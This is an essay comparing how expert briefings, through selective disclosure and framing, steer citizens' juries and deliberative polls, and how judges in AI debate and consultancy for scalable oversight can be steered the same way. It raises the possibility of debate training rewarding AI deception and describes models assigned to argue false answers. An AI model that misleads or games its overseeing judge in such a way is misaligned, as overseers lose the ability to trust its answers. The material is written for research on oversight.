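# How expert-supplied briefings steer lay judges, in citizen deliberation and in AI debate

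## Lay judges and the experts who inform them

A lay judge is someone who must decide a question without being an expert on it. Examples include a member of a citizens' panel on energy policy and a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, who must decide which of two AI systems has given the right answer. Before deciding, lay judges receive a briefing, which may consist of written material, expert testimony or debaters' arguments. Better-informed parties choose its contents, and the judges often cannot tell what those parties left out. Political scientists have studied this dependence in citizen forums since the 1990s. AI researchers took it up in 2018, when a group at OpenAI proposed that people could supervise very capable AI systems by judging debates between them.

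On 8 September 2007, the British government consulted 949 members of the public, at nine events across the UK, on whether energy companies should have the option of building new nuclear power stations. It had already published its preliminary view that they should. A research firm, Opinion Leader, ran the events for the responsible ministry, drafted the handouts, reference sheets and slides, and helped develop the videos. Some participants probably had little other information. According to World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007), 20% of them had not known before that day that nuclear plants were already generating electricity in Britain. By the end, 44% supported the option and 37% opposed it, and the share who were "very concerned" about safety and security had fallen from 61% to 53%.

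Greenpeace complained to the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body. The society's Market Research Standards Board found several places where the materials were inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, enough to create "a material risk" of leading participants towards a particular answer. It also found that the ministry, a client with a declared view, had decided how to respond to the outside reviewers' last round of comments, and that Opinion Leader had approved the resulting changes without seeing all of those comments. The firm rejected the ruling, and its chief executive, quoted in Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008), called the project "sound and fair". According to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*, the government also stood by the outcome and pointed out that the board had rejected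 four of Greenpeace's five complaints.

Some of Greenpeace's objections would hold even if every statement were true. One handout told participants that nuclear power could contribute significantly to Britain's long-term carbon targets. Greenpeace (2007) protested that it left out an estimate by the government's own Sustainable Development Commission, which put the saving from replacing the existing nuclear capacity at only 4% of emissions, measured against 1990 levels. Showing only the true facts that favour one's side is *selective disclosure*, and it changes which facts the judge has. Greenpeace also objected to the colour scheme, which showed nuclear and renewables in green and coal, oil and gas in blue. This is a complaint about *framing*, which means presenting the same facts so that some considerations stand out more than others. Framing changes how the judge interprets the facts.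 Both examples come from the complainant, and the board did not specify which of them it accepted.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

Political scientists have developed more formal versions of such a day. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen wholly or partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a view. Two kinds matter most for studying briefings, because one measures opinions before and after and the other asks for a shared conclusion.

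A deliberative poll measures participants' opinions before and after they deliberate. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, originated the idea in 1988. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first one, held in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. Interviewers surveyed 869 randomly selected British voters and invited them to the weekend event; 301 came. Participants received a briefing booklet, which the newspaper *The Independent* drafted with help from an American foundation, laying out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. They discussed these in randomly assigned small groups, each with a trained moderator, and decided what to ask. They questioned panels of experts for three hours on Saturday and MPs from the three major parties for two hours on Sunday, returning to their small groups after each session. Then they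 filled in the same questionnaire as in the first interview.

Bradburn (1998), in *Polls*, summarizes the design in three words: survey, deliberate, resurvey. He also counts it as a success when the experts help participants frame the problem in different ways. So framing is not in itself a fault. Nobody can present facts without some emphasis, and a judge who has seen several framings is probably better off than one who has seen only one.

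An ordinary poll records what people think, however little they know, while a deliberative poll is meant to reveal what they would think if they knew more and had thought harder. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts over 150 deliberative polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. It describes the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. This strong interpretation assumes that an informed public would reach the same conclusions whichever balanced booklet it had read.

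Luskin and his co-authors acknowledge a further limit of the design. They call the poll a quasi-experiment because it has no randomly assigned control group and because the "treatment" is everything that happens between the two questionnaires (the invitation, the booklet, the small groups, the experts, the conversations in the bar). A shift between the first questionnaire and the second might come from any of these.

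A citizens' jury is smaller, with roughly 12 to 25 people who meet for two to five days, hear witnesses and produce a collective recommendation, sometimes called a verdict (Escobar and Elstub, 2017, *Forms of Mini-publics*). Escobar and Elstub trace the format to Ned Crosby in the United States in 1971. Roberts and Escobar (2015), in *Involving communities in deliberation*, followed three juries in Scottish towns, with 47 people in all. Each jury had to agree on the key principles for deciding about wind farm development and explain its reasons. Escobar (2015) divides the process into three phases.

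- **Information.** On the first Saturday the jurors heard five witnesses, one of them neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Each session combined short presentations of 10 to 15 minutes with questions from the jury.
- **Reflection.** For the next two to three weeks the jurors had an information pack at home, along with the witnesses' written replies to questions left over from the first day.
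- **Deliberation.** On the second Saturday, with no witnesses present, the jurors set their own agenda, worked in small groups and then together, and drew up their principles.

Many mini-publics have only the first and last of these. A jury is meant to reveal the considered judgement of a varied group, with its reasons. It is not meant to estimate the percentage of the population that holds a view, and a jury of 16 is far too small for that. More than one party shapes the jury's briefing. In the Scottish case, a stewarding board whose members held differing opinions about wind farms selected the witnesses. But *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) points out that witnesses generally choose their own evidence, and may come to inform the jury, to argue for a position, or to do both.

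### Debate and consultancy

AI developers also rely on human judges when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than they are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the underlying problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when the human judges have limited skills and time.

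Debate is the best-known proposal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system learns to maximize its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. If training went well, it has learned to give answers it could defend against an opponent.

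"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice mentions that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. The two sides follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and the judge's verdict on that point is treated as the verdict on the whole question.

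There is some mathematics behind the hope that this could work. Replace the human with a simple, fast procedure H that reads a question q and answers yes or no. Alone, H can handle only easy questions. If one system may supply an argument x, then H can handle any question where seeing the right x is enough. Add an opponent who may supply a reply y, and Alice wins only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, only if she has some argument x that still convinces H after every possible reply y. Each further round adds another layer. Irving and his co-authors prove that, with perfect play and enough rounds, a fast judge can correctly settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One of their illustrations is counting the prime numbers below some huge number.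 Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving until the dispute concerns one number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

The three authors offer this only as an analogy, since a human judge is not a fixed procedure and most disputes do not split so neatly. The case for debate with real judges rests instead on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If that holds, a liar facing a competent opponent should usually lose, and training should push both systems towards honesty. If some lies are easy to tell and hard to refute, or if judges fail to recognise a good refutation, the same training rewards deception. The authors said that whether the claim is true in any given setting is an empirical question, and their own test was small,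 using images and an automated judge. The claim is best read as a hypothesis, which later debate experiments tested.

Testing whether the opponent makes any difference requires a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) supplied the usual comparison, *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge knows both possible answers and can question the consultant in an exchange of messages before giving a verdict. In the 2023 version, the judge chooses when to stop, and the consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that a round contains the same amount of argument in both conditions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes a variant with AI judges and a fixed number of rounds, in which every question is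 run twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer.

Michael and his co-authors made the consultant argue for a false answer half the time because they wanted a worst case of training on human feedback, where one expert talks to one person who cannot check the answer. Ordinary chatbot use is rather similar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But an ordinary chatbot is presumably right more than half the time and is not instructed to defend mistakes, so debate's advantage over consultancy does not prove that it would do better than ordinary chatbot use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) responds to this concern with a design that does not force the expert to argue for a false answer.

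AI debate has not reached routine use, as far as is publicly known. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Debate has mostly been tried in experiments, while citizen forums have been in use for decades.

### What the settings share, and where they differ

In each of these settings, someone with limited time and knowledge reaches a verdict based on information that others selected. Researchers in both fields treat this as the weak point. Roberts, Lightbody and their co-authors argue that the validity of a mini-public depends heavily on how organisers select witnesses and how evidence reaches participants. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. Greenpeace made a similar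 point about the colour of the handouts.

The settings also differ in ways that limit how far findings carry over from one to another. Most mini-publics consider questions with no known right answer. The Manchester questionnaire included eight true-or-false items, such as whether British courts could sentence a murderer to death (they could not), but its 49 items on policy preferences had no answer key, and neither did the Scottish jurors' principles. Debate experiments mostly use questions with known answers, so that researchers can calculate *judge accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct. With two options, guessing gives 50%. To make such questions hard for the judge, researchers often create an *information asymmetry*, in which the experts can see evidence that the judge cannot. In the experiments by Michael and his co-authors, the debaters had read a short story and the judge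 had not. Using questions with known answers makes the experiments somewhat artificial, since the people who proposed debate wanted it for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

People who brief a mini-public also differ from AI debaters in their motives. They usually aim to inform it, although four of the five witnesses at each Scottish jury spoke for a side. Even then, organisers invite such witnesses because of the position they represent, whereas AI experiments assign each debater a side, and in the standard two-answer design one of the two debaters must defend a false answer.

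AI debaters can also get far more practice at persuading a judge than human experts do. A witness at a citizens' jury speaks once, for a quarter of an hour. An AI debater can be trained over many rounds and, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal, rewarded when the judge approves its answer, so it adapts to whatever persuades that judge. No human expert has had such a direct way to learn what a particular audience will believe. Whether this helps or harms the judge depends on whether the 2018 hypothesis is right.

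Because of these differences, whether the briefing steered the judges is three separate questions, and studies that answer one often do not answer the others.

1. Did the briefing move opinion? To answer this, researchers need the judges' *prior beliefs*, meaning what they thought before they received it, and some way to separate the briefing from everything else that happened in between.
2. Did it move opinion towards the truth? Only a question with a known answer can settle this. A large shift is no evidence either way, since a skilled liar also produces large shifts.
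3. Would another fair briefing have moved opinion somewhere else? The standards board in the nuclear case asked for materials that were accurate, balanced and comprehensive, which is a reasonable test of fairness. Many different booklets could pass it. To find out whether the choice among them matters, somebody has to give different ones to comparable groups.

The nuclear consultation covers only the start of this list. Worry about safety fell during the day, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the handouts and videos. There is no answer key for whether Britain should build nuclear power stations. All nine events used the same materials, so neither Greenpeace nor the government could know what the 949 participants would have said after reading different ones.

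## Who chooses the briefing material and the witnesses

Most briefings involve more people than the nuclear handouts did. A commissioning body sets the question. Organisers write the reading material, an oversight panel checks it and proposes witnesses, and the witnesses who accept decide what to say. Any of them can bias the briefing without saying anything false.

### Setting the question

The Dutch National Citizens' Assembly on Climate, which met from January to September 2025, had 175 members, drawn by lot to match the population in age, sex, region, education and opinion of climate policy. Its question was how the Netherlands could eat, use things and travel in a way that is better for the climate. *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)* (Eerdmans and Hermans, 2025), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the climate minister, describes how that question was chosen. A group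 of MPs explored possible designs for the assembly, the cabinet proposed a design and a question, parliament discussed them in June 2023, and the cabinet then fixed the wording in a decree. A later cabinet kept it. The members had no part in this because they had not yet been selected, though the decree allowed them to add questions of their own.

The wording of the question points towards households. Electricity generation and whether the country's climate targets are worth their cost are at best marginal to it, so experts on those subjects have less reason to appear. The question was also very large. In their final report, *Advies*, the assembly's members (2025) called it so difficult that it could have filled three assemblies. Drawing on an independent evaluation it had commissioned, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) agreed in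 *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* that the question had proved too broad, and added that this had made it harder to bring in experts.

### Drafting and checking the text

Organisers of deliberative polls normally appoint an advisory group, with people from the main sides of the issue, to review the booklet for accuracy and balance before participants see it. This review guards well against omissions that one side would notice. A Greenpeace representative with a veto over the nuclear handouts, for example, would presumably have insisted on including the 4% estimate. The review is less effective against assumptions that all the members share, or omissions that only an absent party would mind. Its value therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers appoint. Materials can also be disputed after review. Critics attacked those for AmericaSpeaks' 2010 forum on the US federal budget even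 though a politically mixed advisory committee had reviewed them.

Experts often do more at this stage than supply facts. In *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy*, van Beek, Mouter and colleagues (2024) compared the Irish Citizens' Assembly, where experts spoke in person, with a Dutch online exercise in which more than 10,000 people weighed climate policies against one another using experts' estimates of their effects. They found that experts had also influenced the design of the process and the wording of recommendations. Participants in the assembly could at least see who was talking, but the estimates in the online tool looked like plain facts, which could hide the choices experts had made in designing it.

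In the Scottish wind-farm juries, the organisers compiled the jurors' take-home handbook from published sources, and the stewarding board oversaw it. On the second Saturday, two of the organisers acted as "information officers". They answered jurors' questions using only the handbook and the witnesses' presentations, and occasionally challenged a consensus that the jurors had reached too easily. Roberts and colleagues report that the project team found the role useful but risky, because it could carry so much influence. The restriction to existing material kept the officers from adding evidence of their own, but it also meant that a fact missing from both the first Saturday and the handbook would probably stay missing unless a juror happened to know it.

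### Finding witnesses for the Scottish juries

These juries provide an unusually detailed record of how witnesses come to take part, because Roberts and her co-authors interviewed all seven witnesses about six months afterwards, and five of them again after the project published its results. The project tested the method, and no decision depended on it. Its juries, of 15 to 18 people each, met in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, which was close to a proposed one; and Aberfeldy, which already had one.

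The stewarding board determined the range of evidence by choosing the candidate witnesses. The organisers then had to recruit witnesses from its list. They wanted the same five at every jury, which meant three weekend days in different parts of Scotland, with expenses but no fee. They approached 25 people and recruited seven. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments, and half of those mentioned family or caring responsibilities. One of the seven was a member of the stewarding board, because the organisers could find nobody else. They had invited several women, but none could attend, so every witness was a man.

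This last round of selection was unintentional. An unpaid weekend appeals most to people with strong views, or with an employer who wants them there. All three witnesses who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. A carefully balanced list can therefore produce a less balanced panel. The organisers of a Canadian project on electricity similarly approached 34 people to get seven. In *The role of experts in climate assemblies*, Salamon, Lightbody and colleagues (2025) examined 23 British mini-publics on climate change and found little to suggest that organisers considered equality, diversity and inclusion when they recruited experts, although organisers give great attention to all three when they recruit citizens.

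Neutral witnesses are especially hard to find. The one in the Scottish juries was told to explain the wider context "rather as a teacher might". Jurors found him helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral, and one witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". The complaint has some force, because he laid out what the subject was about and was the only witness without an opponent. In each jury's other two sessions, a witness who supported wind farms appeared against one who opposed them.

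The organisers had little control over what the witnesses said. Their written brief asked the partisan witnesses for "evidence, stories and arguments" but did not explicitly ask for references, and few of the witnesses linked to any. The organisers also asked to see slides in advance, but no witness sent them. Some unsupported claims and poor evidence reached the jurors.

### What the witnesses said afterwards

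Each witness thought their own evidence was sound and the others' was doubtful. They accused one another of misrepresenting facts and presenting misleading findings, and three said the organisers should have screened the testimony beforehand. Industry witnesses regarded academics as unaccountable, while others called the industry witnesses mouthpieces. One witness thought it was unfair to put voluntary groups up against companies that could afford "slick presentations". All seven witnesses disliked having one speaker for and one against, mostly because they thought the subject had more than two sides.

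The witnesses also had a low opinion of the jurors. At least three believed their task was to educate the jurors, four doubted the jurors could learn much in the time, and one thought they had taken in nothing. These opinions are weak evidence about the jurors, because the witnesses never saw what the jurors did with the testimony. Most left after their own session, and none was present on the second Saturday.

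The project researchers, who did watch, reported that jurors' questions and discussions concentrated on facts and on clearing up what they had not understood. But two members of the team, Roberts and Lightbody (2017), found in a shorter analysis of the same project, *Experts and evidence in public decision making*, that jurors also responded strongly to anecdotes and emotionally compelling stories. These findings are compatible, because a juror who asks factual questions can still be influenced by a story.

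The stewarding board had chosen witnesses from industry, universities and campaign groups, but no local residents. At least half the witnesses thought that residents' testimony would have improved the sessions. One said that, to convince people of the merits of community-owned renewables, he would not send "someone in a suit" who knew everything about turbines. He would send a person who had recently known nothing and had gone on to develop a successful project. That person's account might be entirely true, and it might teach jurors something no engineer could. Even so, whoever picks that speaker over a resident whose project failed is also choosing which conclusion the testimony will support.

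### Letting participants choose

One response to all this is to take the choice away from the organisers. Roberts and her co-authors rank five ways of selecting witnesses, from the least to the most preferable:

1. The body that commissioned the process recommends them.
2. The oversight panel recommends them.
3. The participants decide how to identify and select them.
4. The participants choose from a menu of candidates who have already agreed to appear.
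5. The participants name the people they want to hear.

The argument for this order is that experts who pick other experts tend to reproduce whatever power they already have over the agenda. But the participants are novices. At the start they may not know what they need to find out, and so cannot know who could tell them. They may also pick witnesses who support what they already think, so a jury at the top of the ranking can still be poorly briefed. The ranking measures independence from the organisers, which is only one thing a lay judge needs. It also rests mainly on democratic theory. Mini-publics have experimented very little with ways of presenting evidence, so little is known about whether juries at step five end up better informed than juries at step two.

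The Scottish juries were at step two. Roberts and her co-authors reviewed nine comparable projects on energy and the environment. All nine began with witnesses the jurors had not chosen, and the longer ones then gave jurors some say. The least balanced was probably the Climate Change Citizens' Summit, held in London in 2007, the same year as the nuclear consultation. Its organisers gave a government speaker 20 minutes and speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia five minutes each. No speaker presented an opposing argument.

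South Australia went much further in 2016, when it convened two juries on whether to expand its role in the nuclear industry. The first, with 50 members, chose witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. The second, with 350, had a list of 200 candidates, 160 suggested by a group of stakeholders and 40 by the jurors themselves. A list partly solves the novices' problem because it shows them who is available, and letting jurors add names keeps the people who write it from having complete control. Letting jurors propose witnesses may also have a practical advantage, since Roberts and Lightbody found that recruitment succeeded more often in projects where jurors had identified the witnesses themselves.

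The Dutch climate assembly tried something similar on a larger scale. *Your voice has been heard* reports that members decided, as far as possible, what information they wanted and which experts and interest groups they would talk to, and that an independent advisory board checked the information for balance. The assembly's chair also supplied scientific findings, existing policy and the views of business and campaign groups. EP Groningen, a university research group in environmental psychology, says members questioned more than 50 experts at the session on 8 March 2025. The university researchers who evaluated the assembly concluded that members had a relatively large say over their sources, and the interior ministry says this brought in a range of perspectives.

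It did not prevent disputes about the briefing. Richard Tol, an economist who spoke at the March session, objected to the organisers' fact-check of three statements by Marcel Crok, a science journalist critical of some climate research. One statement was about whether the benefits of European climate policy exceed its costs. Tol writes in *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog* that the draft fact-check cited a study whose results supported Crok, and that when Crok pointed this out, the organisers published the fact-check without the study. This is only Tol's account, and he shares Crok's doubts about the policy. If it is accurate, the organisers disclosed evidence selectively when checking a witness's facts.

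Climate activists made the opposite complaint. Scientist Rebellion's *With citizens at the wheel, heading in the right direction* says the assembly might have recommended much stronger measures if its information had been "complete and honest". Both critics may be right, each about a different omission, so criticism from both sides does not show that organisers struck the right balance, though they sometimes take it as a sign that they did.

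Outsiders have limited means of deciding who is right. The assembly met behind closed doors, and its members say in their report that this was essential to a free discussion without direct pressure from outside interests. Roberts and her co-authors, by contrast, suggest that live-streaming or publishing testimony might work better than vetting slides, although elsewhere in the same article they say that vetting by the oversight panel may help. The South Australian organisers put much of their juries' work on video. Publishing the expert sessions while keeping the discussions private would seem to address both concerns.

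Letting members choose may also make the public more willing to believe what the experts said. *The Experts the People Want* (Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik) describes a survey experiment designed to test this. Half of the respondents read that the Dutch assembly's members had decided which information they received and which experts attended. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. This isolates the effect of knowing who chose, which is useful for a government that wants the public to trust its assemblies, although the public may be wrong to trust an assembly's sources more.

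### When expert influence becomes undue

Experts are there to influence people, so evidence of influence alone is no criticism. Newig, in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* (2026), reviewed 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics and found substantial evidence that experts affect both the discussions and the recommendations. He names five routes:

- framing
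- deference to the experts' authority
- information asymmetries between experts and citizens
- agenda-setting, or influence over what comes up for discussion
- the facilitators who mediate between experts and citizens

In his view, whether the influence is undue depends on how organisers design the process and on its political context. The five routes are most pronounced when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the selection of experts lacks transparency or diversity. He finds that participants consistently reinterpret what experts tell them and reach their own judgements when assemblies have plenty of time, competing experts, neutral facilitators and safeguards for citizens' autonomy.

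These conditions are plausible but hard to separate, because an organiser who can afford several months of meetings can usually also afford more experts and better facilitators. If such assemblies do well, it is difficult to tell which feature was responsible, or what a short jury with a small budget should spend its money on first.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had most of these advantages and an exceptional number of experts. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens chosen by lot met over seven weekends to propose ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. About 130 experts addressed them or helped with their proposals. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who observed the convention, discusses it in *Politics Without Politicians*, an interview published by demnext. She and Théophile Pénigaud argue in their study of the convention,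 *Citizen Legislators*, that the citizens stayed "on top" and the experts "on tap".

Landemore and Pénigaud distinguish blind deference, which means taking what experts say as beyond dispute, from rational deference, which means relying on experts because of their credentials and record while remaining ready to challenge them. They consider experts' influence undue when experts exploit their listeners' ignorance or abuse their own authority to advance an agenda.

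They saw a good deal of resistance from members. Experts repeatedly recommended a carbon tax, and a small majority of members had privately favoured the idea at first, but the members rejected a national carbon tax in a plenary session. Members of the housing group complained that a 34-page draft by the technical advisers contained too many fines and penalties and "words that did not come from us", and had the advisers correct it. Towards the end, a committee of lawyers turned the proposals into legal language. Members could reject any wording that misrepresented them if at least 15 voted against it. Sixty-eight members took part in the voting, and they rejected 5 of the 95 legal transcriptions.

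The carbon tax is the best of this evidence, since members went against nearly all the advice they had received. But it is an untypical case, because the government had called the convention in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which an earlier carbon tax had set off, and members hardly needed experts to explain the objections. The housing group quickly adopted compulsory energy renovation of homes, a less familiar idea that experts had suggested in the first two weekends, and added subsidies for people who could not afford the work. Landemore and Pénigaud attribute this to the merits of the proposal. They may be right, but when experts support a proposal that also has merit, watching the discussion does not show whether the merits or the experts persuaded the members.

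The 5 rejections out of 95 are even harder to interpret. One would expect a number this low if the lawyers had translated faithfully, and equally if most members could not tell whether they had. The rejections do prove that members were willing to overrule the lawyers when they noticed a problem.

Landemore and Pénigaud were themselves more worried about the convention's governance committee. Its 15 members chose nearly all the experts, rarely at the citizens' request, and decided matters such as whether nuclear energy fell within the mandate. Seven of them belonged to the consultative council that hosted the convention. The council's future was in doubt, and it stood to gain from the convention's success. The final report included surprisingly specific proposals to strengthen the council, although the convention's task was to reduce emissions. Researchers could not attend the committee's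 meetings.

There is also disagreement about how close experts should be to lay judges. In a deliberative poll, experts help prepare the booklet, answer participants' questions on a panel, and otherwise stay away. Landemore and Pénigaud suggest that this may constrain participants more than the French arrangement did, because the experts frame the subject and then leave before anyone has time to question that framing. Months of contact gave the French members that time, but also let the experts help draft the conclusions, which experts in a deliberative poll never do. No study has compared the two arrangements on the same question.

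Through observation and interviews, researchers can detect open pressure. They can record when members interrupted a speaker, reopened a question or felt that a draft was not theirs, and how members understood their own position, none of which appears in a before-and-after questionnaire. These methods are poor at detecting influence that nobody notices, as Landemore and Pénigaud acknowledge. One member told the researchers that he did not feel influenced, given the range of experts available, but he could judge only the range he had seen. The definition of undue influence has a related gap. It requires someone to exploit or abuse, yet a committee can steer an assembly in good faith by inviting the people it happens to know. Members could reject a carbon tax because experts had presented one. If the committee's choice of experts kept another option from being presented, members could not have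 rejected it, and observers would have had no discussion of it to record.

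## How much the briefing changes opinions compared with discussion

Surveys can detect some of the influence that observers miss, since people who never noticed an influence may still answer a question differently afterwards. But a before-and-after survey, like the one in Manchester, measures only the total change in answers to each question, which combines the effects of everything that happened in between. If support for a policy rises by ten points, the booklet may have produced the whole rise, or it may have raised support by fifteen points before the discussion lowered it by five.

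A control group that only answers the surveys before and after the event can rule out the effect of outside news, but it cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. To do that, researchers have surveyed jurors between phases, given a comparison group the information without the discussion, or randomly assigned when each group discusses an issue. Those who surveyed jurors between phases mostly attribute opinion change to the briefing, while those who used comparison groups or random timing mostly attribute it to the discussion.

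### Surveys between the phases of a jury

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury of 12 people on an environmental issue in Far North Queensland, Australia. They surveyed the jurors at the start, between the information phase and the formal discussion, and at the end. Attitudes changed far more during the information phase than during the discussion, and the jurors also said the information phase had affected them most.

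One objection is that the information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, relay the reply that opinions did not drift steadily in one direction or in proportion to the time spent. Goodin and Niemeyer did not conclude that the facts alone had changed opinions. They think jurors deliberate in their own heads while they listen, partly because they know they will soon have to defend a position in front of others. If so, anticipating the discussion causes some of the changes that happen before it starts, and the same material might change opinions much less in someone with no meeting to prepare for.

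Thompson and colleagues applied the method to the three Scottish wind-farm juries and added a survey. Jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each of the two Saturdays, so changes in opinion during the day of testimony, the break and the day of deliberation can be measured separately. The researchers combined the answers into three scales, covering wind power and energy policy, wind farms in the juror's own area, and the planning of wind farms. The first scale runs from −12 to 12 and the other two from −14 to 14, with higher numbers meaning more favourable opinions.

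Averaged over all 47 jurors, opinion became less favourable on every scale. About three-quarters of the fall on energy policy and planning happened on the testimony day, as did nearly nine-tenths of the fall on local wind farms. The two Saturdays gave equal time to information and deliberation, so the objection about phase length does not apply here. But the towns differed widely, as the averages for energy policy show.

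| Jury | Start | After testimony | After the break | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (18) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All jurors (47) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

Helensburgh's 14 jurors account for about two-thirds of the overall fall on the testimony day, on this scale and on the other two. Elsewhere the pattern is much weaker. On the question of wind farms in their own area, Aberfeldy's jurors moved as far on the deliberation day (1.44 points) as on the testimony day (1.45), and Coldstream's moved further (0.87 against 0.40), although changes this small in groups this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran a regression that allowed for similarities among jurors from the same town, and none of the three shifts on the testimony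 day was significant at the 5% level. So the Scottish juries support the Queensland result, but less firmly than the combined averages suggest.

The effect of a briefing evidently depends on who receives it. Helensburgh and Aberfeldy had the same five witnesses and the same handbook, yet the energy scale fell by seven points in Helensburgh and by one in Aberfeldy. The Helensburgh jury was unusual from the start, because the recruits who failed to turn up were mostly moderate supporters of wind power. The one juror who favoured wind farms felt like "the only one" throughout. A nearby nuclear submarine base employed many people, and several jurors preferred nuclear power, as did one of the witnesses. Any of this could have made the case against wind farms more persuasive there.

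The information phase, as Thompson and colleagues call it, also included a lot of talk. Jurors worked in small groups to choose questions for the witnesses, and they chatted over lunch and coffee. The researchers write that "there is deliberation in the information phase". The break between the Saturdays came closer to information alone. During it, 88% of jurors looked for more information in the handbook, in the witnesses' written replies, on the internet or from friends and family, but average opinions overall hardly moved. Perhaps the reading added little to what jurors had already heard from the witnesses. Still, the opinions that changed in Scotland changed mostly during a day of live testimony, questions and informal conversation.

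### Random timing in New Haven

The strongest experimental evidence for the other side comes from a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how 132 residents considered whether to expand passenger service at the local airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new commercial development. Everyone received a booklet on both issues. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen small groups discussed the airport while another eight discussed revenue sharing. Everyone then answered a questionnaire, and the groups switched issues in the afternoon.

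By the midday survey, all the participants had received the same invitation and booklet and had spent the same time at home. The only systematic difference between the two halves was the morning's subject. If the booklet and conversations at home had caused most of the change in opinion, the two halves should have shifted about equally on each issue.

On revenue sharing, average opinion barely changed after the booklet and the time at home, but it shifted after discussion. The opinion index runs from −1 to 1, and positive numbers favour voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over letting each town keep its own revenue. Participants who discussed revenue sharing in the morning rose from −0.15 to 0.16. Those who discussed the airport that morning barely moved on revenue sharing, from −0.07 to −0.09, then rose by 0.32 when they discussed it in the afternoon.

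Opinions on the airport shifted less, and in a different pattern. The groups that discussed the airport in the morning moved 0.17 away from expansion, but the others moved 0.09 without having deliberated on it, and the difference could easily be chance. Neither half moved noticeably after midday. Most of the change had probably happened before the weekend, and Farrar and colleagues suspect that much of it came from conversations with friends, family and coworkers, and some from the booklet.

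They attribute the contrast to familiarity, since people who have already heard most of the arguments about an issue have less to learn about it in a weekend. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Before receiving the booklet, participants answered 39% of the airport questions correctly and 25% of those on revenue sharing, though each score rests on only two questions.

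Because the timing was random, the result for revenue sharing is hard to dismiss. But it measures the effect of the whole session, which combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates. The experiment therefore separates what happened at the event from what happened at home, but it doesn't separate discussion from briefing, because the experts were part of the briefing too.

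### Information without discussion

An Irish experiment tried to isolate the effect of the information. In 2011 a project called We the Citizens brought 100 people together for a weekend as a pilot for a national citizens' assembly. One session was about how Ireland should close its budget deficit. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared these people with 101 others who had expressed interest but could not attend, and who received the experts' papers for that session. Another group answered the study's two surveys without attending or receiving the papers.

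Among those who attended, support for water charges rose from 62% to 85% and opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91%. The group that received only the papers showed no significant change on any of these questions.

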